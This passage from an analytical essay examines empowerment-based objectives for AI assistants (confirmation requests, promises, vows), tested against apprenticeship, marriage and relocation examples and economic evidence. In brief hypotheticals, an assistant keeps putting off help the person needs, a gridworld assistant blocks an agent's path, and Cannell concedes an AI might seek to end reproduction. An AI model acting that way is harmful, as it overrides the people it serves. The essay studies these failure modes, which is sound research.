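Here p = (1 − ε)^k is the chance that all k answers are right, and q = 1 − p − ε^k is the chance that they disagree. In the remaining cases, every answer is wrong and the assistant permanently does the wrong thing.

With γ_h = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the capability is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best k is therefore 2, which means the assistant asks for one confirmation. In the 2025 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham do not discount the first round of answers. The figures for one and two confirmations become 0.984 and 0.988, so the assistant asks for two. The best number of confirmations evidently depends on small details of the model, but it is finite in both versions. If the assistant required a hundred matching answers, the capability would drop to about 0.00002, because hardly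 anyone would ever manage to give them.

Asking again also preserves the person's power to decide, because they can still change their mind until the assistant acts. The formula leaves out this benefit because it covers an assistant that considers only the person's power at the start. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant that also considered later power would ask more often, but would still obey eventually, because otherwise the person could not attain A or B. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since that measure is based on the assumption that people make no mistakes.

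The proof relies on the assistant fixing k in advance. An assistant that could decide again after each answer would face the apprentice's problem, because asking another question leaves the person with two possible outcomes instead of the one that acting leaves. If the person expected it to act next time, one more question would always look harmless.

Goal-attainment power does not always favour signing the standing offer. If the person can sign alone next year, waiting scores 4.34 bits and signing 4.07 at γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, and no other value of γ_h reverses the order. If the person needs the assistant's help to sign, and the assistant plans to keep putting it off, the score for waiting falls to 2.74 bits, well below the score for signing. The measure depends on the assistant's plans, so every goal that requires signing counts as zero if the person waits.

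A plan to help after a fixed delay scores in between. Waiting scores 4.34 bits if the assistant will help after one year, 4.14 after two and 3.96 after three. An assistant that judged its plans this way, and kept to them, would put off the apprenticeship for two years at most. This limit comes from the discount. With γ_h = 1, even a thirty-year delay would not lower the score, and only a plan never to help would.

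## Modelling how the person and others act after the commitment

Every score for a commitment depends on an assumption about what the person and the other people involved will do afterwards. For example, an assistant's plan never to help with signing lowered the score for waiting, even though the contract was the same. Some penalties come from this assumption alone, and a longer horizon cannot remove them.

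### What a person could do and what they tend to do

Salge and colleagues explain that channel capacity is calculated as if the agent were free to choose any action, whatever it usually does. Suppose a wife can leave her husband in any year, and that leaving and staying lead to different lives. Her capacity for this choice is 1 bit whether she is close to leaving or has not thought of it in forty years, so being committed to staying does not lower her score.

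*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses behaviour-based influence instead. This is the information that a person's actions carry about later states when the person acts as they really tend to. For an action A and a later state S⁺,

I(A; S⁺) = H(A) − H(A|S⁺) ≤ H(A)

A choice can therefore never carry more information than its own entropy, which is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will choose. If a person chooses one of two options with probability q, the entropy is

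H(A) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If a wife stays with probability 0.99 each year, each year's decision scores at most 0.081 bits, compared with up to 1 bit if she is equally likely to stay or leave. A longer horizon does not raise these limits, because the limit depends only on how likely she is to choose each option. A wife who would never leave scores zero for this decision at any horizon or discount.

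Myers and colleagues add up the influence of successive actions, so the number of decisions matters too. If separated couples can always reunite, the decision comes up every year and the torn wife keeps her higher limit. If separation is final, she faces the decision for only two years on average, so her total is at most 2 bits. Without discounting, the wife who stays with probability 0.99 could then accumulate up to 2.7 bits over forty years, or up to 0.45 bits if her probability of staying were 0.999.

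The limit covers only the decision to stay, and a married person makes many others. Suppose that each year a couple live either together or apart, and the wife chooses evenly among four plans in each case. Her choices have an entropy of 3 bits if she is equally likely to live together or apart, and 2.08 bits if she stays with probability 0.99. If her commitment built enough trust to give her eight plans instead of four when they live together, the second figure would rise to 3.07 bits. A devoted spouse can therefore have as much influence as a doubtful one, but only if the model includes what they do within the marriage.

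### Why use actual behaviour?

Myers and colleagues want an assistant to help people reach the states they are likely to want, rather than all possible states. The assistant can use people's actions as evidence of what they want without inferring a goal. In one test, a simulated cook in a ring-shaped kitchen put an onion into an empty pot while another pot was nearly full. The assistant waited, then added an onion to the pot the cook had chosen.

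Using actual behaviour also avoids a problem with estimates based on random action, in which an apprentice who is free to quit almost never qualifies. If real apprentices stay with probability 0.99 each year, 97 per cent finish, so a simulation of their behaviour would easily reach the 32 situations that follow.

However, the same evidence lowers the score for the decision to stay married, because a wife's choice to stay carries less information the more certain she is that she wants the marriage. An assistant that tried to raise this part of the score would get a higher score if its user had doubts about the marriage.

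Heitzig and Potham avoid this by asking, for each possible goal, how the person would act if they had that goal. A devoted wife who could leave if she wanted to gets full credit for being able to leave, but a wife who would stay out of habit even if she wanted to leave does not. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, they suggest modelling people as acting partly from habit, which reflects social norms, and partly from imperfect reasoning. If habit and norms meant that a wife who wanted to leave would manage it only one time in five, the goal of leaving would add 0.2², or 0.04, to the sum behind her score instead of 1. This seems closer than either of the other measures to what people usually mean by being free to leave.

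Imperfect reasoning can even make a smaller choice score higher. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who faces k options and picks the one they want r times as often as any other single option. With the exponent ζ = 2, the person's power is

log₂ k + 2 log₂(r / (r + k − 1))

At r = 5, the person gets what they want 63 per cent of the time with four options and 42 per cent of the time with eight. Four options then score 0.64 bits and eight score 0.47. A marriage that narrowed eight situations to four would not lower this person's score, even in its first year. For someone with r above about 6.7, eight options would score higher than four.

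### Plans fixed in advance and plans that respond

The usual n-step score uses open-loop plans, which fix every action in advance. This causes no problem in a world without chance, but much of the benefit of a close relationship comes from responding to events nobody could have predicted.

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, extended the theory to agents that respond to what they observe. He used directed information, which measures how much the actions so far reveal about each new observation, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. With O for observations, the formula that appears in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) amounts to

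I(A → O) = the sum over steps t of I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

Closed-loop empowerment is the highest value this sum can take over all ways of responding. Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy worked through an example in which feedback increased empowerment. Feedback cannot reduce it, because a person who can respond can also ignore what happens and follow a fixed plan. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from the directed-information version because it is more general. The sum in this version covers every observation along the way as well as the last one, so differences between paths also count towards the score.

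*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) includes a gridworld in which chance events can reset the agent. With fixed (open-loop) plans, the risk of a reset rises quickly with the length of the plan. Estimated empowerment at the centre of the grid therefore falls as plans get longer, and it is highest in a corridor in one corner. With plans that respond to the current state, empowerment at the centre grows with the length of the plan. An agent that relied on the open-loop estimate would leave the centre for the corridor, which is the worse position, and a longer horizon would make this error larger.

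The same can happen to a marriage. In an invented example, a couple can pursue any of four shared projects. Each year brings one of two equally likely events, such as an illness or a job offer, and each event calls for a different response from the wife. A wrong response ends the project. If she had stayed single, she could have brought about either of two outcomes for certain, which is 1 bit of empowerment.

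| Horizon (years) | Single | Married, responses fixed in advance | Married, responding each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 2.32 |

If the wife must fix her plan in advance (open loop), she has to guess each year's event, so her chance of success halves every year. If she can respond to events (closed loop), she can complete any of the four projects or deliberately let the project fail, so she has five possible outcomes at every horizon. The open-loop score has no penalty for marriage at one year and a growing penalty after that, which is the reverse of the claim under test. The closed-loop score has no penalty at any horizon.

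Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while making the computation much harder. That may be true of mazes, where little happens that an agent would need to respond to, but it is a poor assumption for marriage. Even if each year had a 90 per cent chance of going as expected, a plan that allowed for nothing unexpected would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

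### Promises that other people can plan around

An apprentice's prospects also depend on whether the master keeps the contract. Suppose that if the master breaks it, the apprentice has to take a single job they did not choose. As with the final examination in the worked example, the score from the fourth year onward is 5 bits multiplied by the chance of finishing. If the master has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the contract each year, the score is 3.65 bits, still above the 3 bits for declining. At 20 per cent, the score is 2.56 bits, and signing scores lower than declining at every horizon.

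A promise can increase another person's empowerment without adding an outcome. Suppose two people each choose between two towns, and the only outcome measured is whether they end up in the same one. If the first chooses by tossing a coin, nothing the second does changes the chance that they meet, so the second scores 0 bits. If the first has promised to be in a particular town, the second can decide whether they meet, and scores 1 bit. Capdepuy found more generally that coordination between agents can increase their empowerment in some shared environments.

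Some models with several agents do not represent promises. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats other agents' actions as interference that reduces each agent's control over its own future. The paper tested this on two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon. When both agents pursued empowerment, one came to dominate if their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated if their strengths were similar. Each agent chose its actions by assuming that the other would do nothing. If a husband has promised to look after the children every Tuesday, a model of this kind would leave out the options that his promise gives his wife, because it would treat his actions as interference or assume he does nothing.

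Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant pursuing their measure has reason to make promises. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The assistant can bind itself at the start to any fixed rule that states what it will do in each situation.
- There is only one person, who plans perfectly but is unsure what the assistant will do and gives some probability to every action it has not ruled out.
- None of the person's possible goals concerns whether the assistant makes a promise.
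- The assistant always takes the action with the highest score.

The assistant then does best to promise exactly what it would have done anyway. It acts the same way with or without the promise, so the person could keep their old plan and attain every goal just as reliably. But knowing what the assistant will do may help them find a better plan. The promise therefore never reduces the person's power and usually increases it.

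This promise changes only what the person believes. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant maximising channel capacity would have no reason to commit itself, because it does not model people's beliefs. The promise about the two towns raised capacity only because it replaced a coin toss with a definite choice. A promise can affect capacity by changing what someone does, but not by reassuring a person about something that would have happened anyway.

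The result depends on how the model describes people's expectations. In the 2025 version of the theory, the person expects the worst action that the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this to give the assistant a reason to commit, not because it is realistic. The proposition therefore shows that a measure can reward promises, but it doesn't estimate how much real people gain from them.

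### Vows between two people

Applying this reasoning to spouses goes beyond what the proof covers. The measure counts only the person's power, so the assistant gives up nothing that affects the score, while a spouse who makes a vow gives up options of their own. The assistant also knows what it would have done without the commitment, whereas few people know what they would otherwise do over the next thirty years.

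Still, goal-attainment power shows what a wife may gain if her husband is reliable. Suppose there are four joint projects, and that she could attain whichever one she wanted with probability p. Leaving aside her present situation, and with ζ = 2, her power is

log₂(4p²)

This is 2 bits if p = 1 and 0 bits if p = 0.5, although four projects are possible in both cases. She will stay for any project she wants, so p depends on whether her husband stays. Suppose a project takes ten years. If he stays with probability 0.95 each year, p is 0.60 and her power is 0.52 bits. If a vow raises the yearly probability to 0.99, p is 0.90 and her power is 1.71 bits. For a project that takes thirty years, her power is −2.44 bits without the vow and 1.13 bits with it. So a person's steadfastness, which reduced their own behaviour-based influence, increases their partner's power, and the increase is larger for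 longer projects.

A conditional vow can give the partner even more choice. Heitzig and Potham describe an assistant with several buttons, each of which binds it to a different rule when the person presses it. Similarly, a husband who promises to move wherever his wife finds work gives her more places to choose from than one who promises to stay in one town.

Because a vow narrows one person's outcomes and widens another's, its score depends on whom the modeller counts. Suppose each spouse can bring about four outcomes for certain, and that making a vow halves the number for the spouse who makes it and quadruples the number for the other. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people with a formula that gives more weight to those who have less. For two people with powers I₁ and I₂, it is

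P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂))

A higher ξ makes the measure more averse to inequality. The table uses ξ = 1.

| Who makes a vow | Husband's bits | Wife's bits | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Husband only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |

The husband loses 1 bit by making a vow whatever his wife does, since his score falls from 2 to 1 if she makes none and from 4 to 3 if she does. The same is true for her. Two assistants that each looked after one spouse would both advise against the vow, leaving each spouse with 2 bits instead of the 3 that mutual vows would give. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Changing the planning horizon doesn't change the advice if the numbers of outcomes stay the same from year to year. The couple can avoid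 the problem by making each vow conditional on the other, as a wedding does.

When only the husband makes a vow, the sum rises because his wife gains more than he loses, but P falls because he is left with so little. Heitzig and Potham show that at ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other's loss of that bit. Their measure would therefore fall if such a vow left the husband without any choice, however much it helped his wife.

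A modeller could instead score the couple as a single agent, but a vow never raises that score if it is measured by channel capacity. This approach assumes that the two people plan everything together, so they don't need promises, and a vow only removes some of their joint plans. Heitzig and Potham also mention measuring how well a group can attain collective goals, given how its members really behave. On that measure, a vow raises the couple's score if it makes them more likely to finish what they start together. Evidence on divorce law and investment in marriage is relevant to whether it does.

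## Checking whether real commitments widen later outcomes

The worked examples used invented numbers for the outcomes that an apprenticeship or a marriage makes possible. The numbers for a real commitment have to come from evidence about people who made that commitment.

Much of the available evidence shows whether people end up better off, not whether they have more outcomes to choose from. Suppose training raises a joiner's pay by a tenth, but only one workshop within reach hires joiners. The joiner still has only one reachable outcome, so the empowerment score stays at 0 bits. If training instead left pay unchanged but made three more workshops willing to hire the joiner, four outcomes would be within reach and the score would rise to 2 bits.

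Higher pay can widen a person's choices. A joiner who earns enough to live on in three days can choose between a short week and a long one, and may be able to use savings to reach a distant town. But a modeller cannot work out how many such outcomes to add from average pay alone.

Simply comparing people who commit with people who don't is unreliable, because the two groups usually differ from the start. Couples who marry may already trust each other more than those who don't. The more useful studies rely on events that the people affected did not choose, such as a change in the law, a plant closure or a volcanic eruption.

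### Whether couples invest less when divorce is easier

Between 1967 and 1978, 29 American states began to allow unilateral divorce, in which either spouse can end the marriage without the other's consent and without proving fault. In *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, Stevenson (2006) used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to measure the change among couples in their first two years of marriage. She compared states that adopted the law between the censuses with states that did not. She chose newlyweds because easier divorce may end bad marriages sooner, which would make the remaining couples look more committed than before.

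Under unilateral divorce, newlyweds were about 10 per cent less likely to have one spouse working while the other studied. They were 8 per cent more likely to both work full-time, and the wife was 5 per cent more likely to have a job. They were also 6 to 8 per cent less likely to have a child, depending on which controls Stevenson used. Home ownership did not change overall.

When one spouse works while the other studies, the one working gives up time and money now and expects to share the higher earnings later. If the graduate can leave without their partner's consent, the working spouse has less reason to count on that share.

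In the table of apprenticeship contracts, quitting became free but the 32 later situations stayed the same, so this change could only raise the score. Stevenson's results suggest that exit rules and later outcomes are connected in marriage. A modeller who removes a barrier to leaving should therefore consider whether the commitment will still lead to as many possible outcomes.

The effect on schooling is small for the average couple, however. The 10 per cent fall was 1.3 percentage points, which implies that about 13 per cent of newlywed couples had this arrangement to begin with. If a degree doubled the number of outcomes within the student's reach, it would be worth 1 bit, and the average loss would be 0.013 bits. If divorce in the invented marriage were immediate and free, the number of situations within reach after three years would rise from 7 to 12, a gain of 0.78 bits. Couples may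 cut back on other things over a long marriage, but the lost support for schooling would offset only a small part of that gain.

Not all of these investments widen choice. Supporting a spouse's studies probably gives the student more kinds of work to choose from. But as Stevenson points out, a wife who specialises in running the home gives up the chance to develop skills that employers pay for. If a more binding marriage encourages her to do this, it may make the household run better while reducing the number of jobs she could take. Having a child rules out some plans and makes others possible, and the census does not record how many of each.

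Later studies suggest that outcomes depend on how a divorcing couple's property is divided as well as on who can leave. Blair and Neilson, in *Divorce and Property Division Laws Shape Human Capital Investment*, found that both men and women were less likely to get a bachelor's degree in states with unilateral divorce. The effect was strongest among people who made their educational choices while the law was in force, and in states that required an even split of assets. They conclude that easier divorce discourages education only where property rules create the wrong incentives, such as letting a spouse leave with half of what the other has built up. A modeller should therefore record what each spouse keeps after a divorce as well as how long the divorce takes.

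Couples may also create their own barriers to leaving. Stevenson found that home ownership rose by 3 percentage points in states that stopped considering fault when dividing property. In *Collateralized Marriage*, Lafortune and Low (2023) model a jointly owned asset as collateral when the law makes it hard for spouses to bind themselves. If houses serve this purpose in practice, how hard it is to leave can vary greatly between couples under the same divorce law.

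Divorce law may also change who marries whom. Reynoso (2018), in *The impact of divorce laws on the equilibrium in the marriage market*, found that people became more likely to marry partners similar to themselves after their state adopted unilateral divorce. Stevenson's estimates include any such effect, so they do not show how much an already married couple would change its behaviour if the law changed.

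Unmarried people may also respond to easier divorce. In *Divorce Law and Women's Labor Supply*, Stevenson found that unilateral divorce led more women to join the labour force, whether or not they were married. Single women may have expected marriage to offer less security and prepared to support themselves. If so, easier divorce also changes the options of people who don't marry, and the modeller has to recalculate the penalty using new scores for both marrying and staying single.

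The evidence on marriage does not fit a pattern of early loss and later gain, or the reverse. Stevenson's study ends after two years, before most of the degrees in question could have led to a career. She notes that couples may have postponed some investments and abandoned others. To include what a supported degree makes possible, a horizon would need to cover the rest of the course and the search for work afterwards, but the study gives no figure for how many years that takes. The study compares marriages that are easier to leave with ones that are harder to leave, so it does not show whether marrying opens more outcomes than staying single.

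### Vocational training over a working life

For apprenticeships, the evidence on pay and employment covers much longer periods. In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (2015), Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues compared men educated for a particular trade or type of job with men who had a general academic education. Their main data came from a mid-1990s survey, and they concentrated on 11 countries where vocational education was common.

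Hanushek and colleagues found that, at 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to be in work than men with a vocational one. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points with every ten years of age, so men with a general education were more likely to be in work from about age 49. Allowing for differences in literacy raised that age to 54.

The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many trainees combine school with an apprenticeship. In a much larger German survey from 2006, the crossover came earlier. Even when the analysis excluded occupations in which most workers often stand, men with a general education began 13.6 points behind, caught up at 43 and were 11.5 points ahead by 65, so physical wear and tear is unlikely to explain the reversal. In the German data, general education overtook vocational education on pay even sooner, at about 30.

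On pay and employment, an apprenticeship therefore compares well with general education at first and badly later. If training starts at 16, the horizon has to exceed about 14 years to include the reversal in German pay, and 27 to 38 years to include the reversal in employment. A longer horizon would thus add a penalty, contrary to the claim under test that it would remove one.

Discounting leads to the same conclusion. Hanushek and colleagues calculated lifetime earnings by combining the chance of being in work at each age with average pay. They discounted later earnings by 3 per cent a year, then found the discount rate at which the two kinds of education would be worth the same. The last column of the table converts that rate into a yearly discount factor.

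| Country | Higher lifetime earnings at 3 per cent | Lead | Break-even rate | Discount factor below which vocational education is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | General education | 24% | 9.6% | 0.91 |
| Denmark | General education | 6% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Switzerland | Vocational education | 8% | 1.0% | 0.99 |

In the worked example, signing scored higher only if the modeller gave later years enough weight, but in these countries more weight on later years favours general education. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Schneider and colleagues used, a Swiss apprentice would come out ahead, a German one would come out behind, and there would be almost no difference in Denmark.

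These calculations depend partly on the estimated early advantage of vocational training, which Hanushek and colleagues consider less certain than the later decline. People choose their type of education, and those who choose an apprenticeship may find work quickly for reasons other than their training. The estimate of the later decline assumes only that such differences stay the same from one generation to the next. Hanushek and colleagues checked this by allowing for literacy and parents' education and by comparing men with similar backgrounds, and the pattern remained.

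Hanushek and colleagues also studied workers in Austria who lost their jobs when their plant closed. They matched 3,417 of these workers, aged 35 to 55, with 21,504 similar workers whose plants stayed open, and followed them for up to ten years after the closure. The records did not include education, so they used blue-collar work as a rough sign of vocational training. Compared with their matched groups, blue-collar workers under 50 lost less employment than white-collar workers, but those over 50 lost more. Measured by the absolute fall in employment instead, the two groups did equally well after 50.

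The plant closures come closer than the pay figures to testing whether people have a choice. When a closure removes one outcome, a worker who finds a new job could reach at least one other. But a worker with two job offers and a worker with twenty are both recorded as back in work, so the number of alternatives remains unknown.

The number of kinds of work people can choose from can affect their empowerment score more than the employment gap does. Suppose that late in life, nine in ten people with a general education and eight in ten former apprentices can enter the work they choose, and the rest have no choice. If each group has 32 kinds of work to choose from, the scores are 4.5 and 4 bits. If former apprentices had 50 kinds instead, their score would be slightly higher than 4.5 bits despite their lower chance of finding work. We can't tell from employment figures alone which case is closer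 to the truth.

Hanushek and colleagues cite a German study by Fitzenberger and Kunze, which found that some people who had completed apprenticeships later changed occupation, and one by Gathmann and Schönberg, which found that the skills different occupations require overlap considerably. A trained cabinetmaker may therefore be able to do other kinds of work. But people with a general education can change occupation too, and whichever group can reach more occupations gets the higher score.

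Later training may be one reason why people with a general education do better in the long run. About 37 per cent of men with a general education had taken job-related training in the previous year, compared with 30 per cent of men with a vocational education. In the three apprenticeship countries, the difference grew with age. A person who can retrain easily at 45 may be able to enter occupations they have never tried. Hanushek and colleagues could not tell whether general education made retraining easier or helped people adapt in some other way.

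These results don't show what an apprentice gives up during training, because the study left out people still in education. An apprentice who cannot quit may have little choice during the contract, then good prospects for some years, then worse prospects than someone with a general education. If the number of outcomes within reach followed the same course, signing would score higher than declining only at middle horizons. It did follow that course in the invented contract where the person who declined could reach 40 situations from the tenth year, but no discount factor favoured signing.

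The alternative to apprenticeship in this comparison is general education, which is itself a commitment of several years, and every man in the study had finished secondary school. The results are therefore much more relevant to a teenager choosing between an apprenticeship and an academic course than to the person in the worked example, whose only alternative was unskilled work and who might gain from the apprenticeship at every age.

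### Leaving a place and staying in it

Few people settle in a town at random, so economists have studied people who had to leave their homes. These studies can show what happens when someone loses their local ties, but a forced move also changes the person's house, school and access to work.

Chile's government cleared slums in Santiago between 1979 and 1984. About two-thirds of the families had to move to new housing estates, mostly on the edge of the city, while the rest received new housing on or near their old site. *Sent Away* (Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera, 2025) followed 33,624 children from both groups into adulthood. Because the choice between relocating families and rehousing them on site depended on site features such as flood risk and land prices, the study compared children from slums with the same estimated probability of being relocated.

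The children who had to move earned 10.4 per cent less as adults and had 0.65 fewer years of schooling. A 2026 version of *Sent Away* gives almost the same figures, 10.2 per cent and 0.62 years. Children aged 12 or under when they moved suffered most.

Broken networks were one likely cause, because the government sometimes split families from one slum between several estates. But the new estates were also larger and further from the city centre. These changes and neighbourhood quality together accounted for about 65 per cent of the earnings gap. The result is consistent with local ties helping people, but a modeller cannot attribute the whole loss to breaking those ties.

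As adults, 61 per cent of the children who moved still lived in the municipality that the government had sent them to. This was a third higher than the share of the other children who stayed in theirs. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera interpret this as a sign that the children who moved were stuck in places with few opportunities. Staying went together with lower pay and less secure work, which makes a free preference for the area less likely, though it doesn't prove that they couldn't leave.

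When an underground station opened near the new estates, the earnings gap shrank by 20 to 40 per cent over the next ten years, mainly because more people found formal jobs near the stations. This is among the clearest examples of wider choice in these studies, because the line put more workplaces within daily reach. It also suggests that some of the gap came from distance, which a modeller can include without measuring friendship or trust.

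Other forced moves had the opposite result. Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson (2022), in *The Gift of Moving*, studied an Icelandic town where lava covered a third of the houses. Families who lost their houses were much more likely to leave for good. For their children, moving because of the lava greatly raised lifetime earnings and education, although Nakamura and colleagues stress that the estimates are very uncertain.

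The parents could already have left town before the eruption, and the lava took away their option of staying in the same house, so on a simple count their options shrank. Yet their children later earned more. The children's extra education may well have opened more occupations to them. But the children's higher earnings do not show that the eruption gave the parents a wider choice, and a measure of the parents' empowerment might record only the loss.

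*Moved to Opportunity*, a study of public housing demolitions in Chicago, also found benefits. Families who had to leave received vouchers that helped them rent in less disadvantaged neighbourhoods. As young adults, their children were more likely to have a job, earned more and had fewer arrests for violent crime than children from nearby public housing that remained standing.

Some families in American public housing chose to move using vouchers that a federal programme, Moving to Opportunity, offered by lottery. The lottery made the families with and without vouchers comparable. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, children who moved to a lower-poverty neighbourhood before age 13 were more likely to go to college and later earned more.

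The destinations explain at least part of the difference between these results. The Chilean families had no say in where they went, and most ended up further from work. The American vouchers paid for homes in better areas and gave families some choice among them. A modeller therefore needs to describe both where a person would settle and where else they could move. Giving every long stay the same bonus for local ties would produce the wrong score for either the Chilean or the American families.

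The studies do not support a single pattern for settling down. Staying on the old site was better for children in Santiago, while leaving was better for children in Chicago and probably in Iceland. The effects also took a long time to appear. A five-year-old who moved would not show up in the Chilean earnings figures until about 20 years later, and the researchers measured earnings up to age 60. A planning horizon of less than two decades would miss most of these effects.

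In all these studies the main gains and losses went to the children, so even a model with a longer horizon will miss them if it scores only the parent. The modeller has to decide whether a parent's score should include what a son or daughter can do later. The studies also don't show what happens to an adult who moves to a town by choice, makes friends there and remains free to leave. In the worked example, being known in the town opened four local situations, but these studies give no evidence for choosing four rather than two or twenty.

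### From averages to one person's options

An average effect can hide large differences between people. Nakamura and colleagues found that the benefits of leaving the Icelandic town were very unequal. The average loss of 0.013 bits from reduced support for schooling under the American divorce laws could mean that most couples lost nothing and a few students lost a whole bit. Stevenson reports that she and Justin Wolfers found fewer suicides among women and less domestic violence after states introduced unilateral divorce. Being able to leave a violent marriage matters far more than the average effect on investment suggests.

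The range of outcomes in a group can also be much wider than the range open to any one member. Suppose a survey finds 100 qualified cabinetmakers spread evenly over ten occupations. The survey results would be the same whether each of them could have entered all ten occupations, and so had 3.32 bits, or had the talent or contacts for only one, and so had zero bits.

Results may not carry over to other countries. Hanushek and colleagues found no reversal in employment in Chile, Italy, New Zealand and the United States, where fewer people had a clearly vocational education. They suggest that vocational education did better in Switzerland than in Germany or Denmark because slower economic growth had made Swiss skills go out of date less quickly. For a would-be apprentice, how fast the trade is expected to change may therefore matter more than the average for all trades.

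Evidence for long horizons is also necessarily old. The men who were 49 in the mid-1990s survey had been 16 in the early 1960s. A modeller who uses their experience to score an apprenticeship that starts today assumes that today's qualifications will affect the next 33 years of a person's life much as theirs did. Evidence from the divorce laws of the 1970s has a similar problem, because women's education and work have changed so much since then. A longer horizon includes more of a commitment's effects but makes the estimates of them less reliable.

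A more direct test would follow people who entered a lottery for the same training places. Researchers could find out at several dates which jobs employers would offer each person and which towns the person could afford to live in. Recording only the jobs people took would miss some of these options, because someone may turn down many good offers to keep one job for life.

Without such a study, a modeller can work backwards from the score. In the original apprenticeship, signing scores higher from the fourth year only if the qualification opens more than 8 situations, which means more than two kinds of work in each of the four towns. Former apprentices and local employers could probably say whether that is realistic for a particular person, even though they could not estimate the average effect of apprenticeships across a country.

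## Judging whether a long-horizon score stands for what the person values

Suppose a modeller has good evidence that an apprenticeship opens 32 situations, and signing scores higher than declining from the fourth year onwards. The higher score means that signing lets the person bring about more outcomes. Signing may still be worse for them if it rules out the one outcome they want. A high score is evidence of a good choice only if what a person can reach is a fair guide to what they value.

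### The argument that options and values converge

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes the boldest case for trusting long-horizon scores. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals pursue the same intermediate ones. Someone who wants to found a hospital and someone who wants to sail round the world both benefit from staying healthy, saving money and making allies. Cannell claims that the further ahead people plan, the more alike their best plans become, until the plans for nearly all reasonable goals merge into a "golden path" that empowerment estimates directly. If so, an AI could serve people's long-term values without learning what they are.

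Cannell uses the same argument against the worry that any proxy goes wrong once an AI pursues it hard enough. On this view, empowerment is an unusually robust proxy because nearly every goal requires it. The values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so an AI that fixed them in place could do lasting harm. A person of 20 may not want the same career at 60, but will probably still want health and money.

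Cannell cites a gridworld experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques as early evidence. An assistant tried to keep many states within another agent's reach, without knowing what that agent wanted. A large reward lay at the end of a tunnel, where the agent would have few moves. The assistant blocked the agent's path to the tunnel when its planning horizon was short, and got out of the way when it was longer. This matches the claim that only short horizons penalise commitment. However, the agent could presumably walk back out of the tunnel, so the result is weak evidence about commitments that are hard to leave.

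The convergence argument is strongest for the steps that different plans share. A future cabinetmaker and a future nurse both benefit from savings and good health, but their plans separate when one signs with a master and the other enrols in a nursing school. People usually make commitments at such points, where a measure of what all goals have in common gives little guidance. Planning further ahead helps only if the plans later converge again. Cannell has in mind people who might live for a thousand years or more, which leaves far more time for plans to converge than a forty-year working life does.

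Cannell also names exceptions, mainly sexual attraction and the love, empathy and altruism that bind people to family and allies. He accepts that an AI that empowered only a few specific people might seek to end reproduction. By this account, a long-horizon score is more trustworthy for an apprenticeship, which mostly concerns skill and income, than for a marriage.

Cannell suggests that the AI learn short-term values directly from people and use empowerment only for the long term. A marriage vow does not fit this division, because the wish to still be married to one particular person in thirty years is a long-term value that is as specific as any short-term one.

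### A proof that links empowerment to reward

Cannell's argument is informal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem on the same question. Myers and colleagues imagine a person whose goals take the form of a reward for each state. The person chooses actions with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after the action. A higher β means that they choose the better action more reliably. If γ is close enough to 1, then

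√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is the discounted sum of the influence of the person's actions, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). J is the person's reward, averaged over all the goals they might have and scaled between 0 and 1.

The proof has two main steps. First, when γ is close to 1, the later state is so far ahead that a present action has no direct effect on it. The action still carries information about that state only because it reveals what the person wants and will keep pursuing. Second, people who have little to gain from choosing well choose almost at random, so their actions reveal little about their goals. If a person's actions reveal a lot, that person's choices must therefore bring a good deal of reward.

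The theorem sets a minimum for average reward but does not rank two choices. At β = 5, an empowerment of 0.5 bits guarantees an average reward of at least 0.32, and 0.25 bits guarantees at least 0.23. The choice with more empowerment could still have an actual average reward of 0.4 while the other has 0.9. The proof also does not establish how large γ must be for the inequality to hold, so it may not cover the γ = 0.9 that Myers and colleagues used in their experiments.

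Two assumptions matter for commitments. One is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so that no state is more likely than another to be the one they want. Across the 8 ordinary situations and the 32 in the trade, the person's favourite would then get about 11 per cent of the total weight on average, and the chance that any single situation gets more than half would be about 1 in 14 billion. The assumption therefore almost rules out someone who wants one particular life. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for other distributions of goals, with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. But the correction requires knowledge of people's goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

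The other assumption is that the person can reach every state, given enough time. A vow that permanently rules out some states violates this assumption, and the inequality can then fail. Suppose a person makes one permanent choice between two equally likely lives. Anyone who sees their life decades later can tell which they chose, so the choice carries 1 bit however long the delay. At β = 1, the theorem would allow at most 0.2 bits, because J cannot exceed 1.

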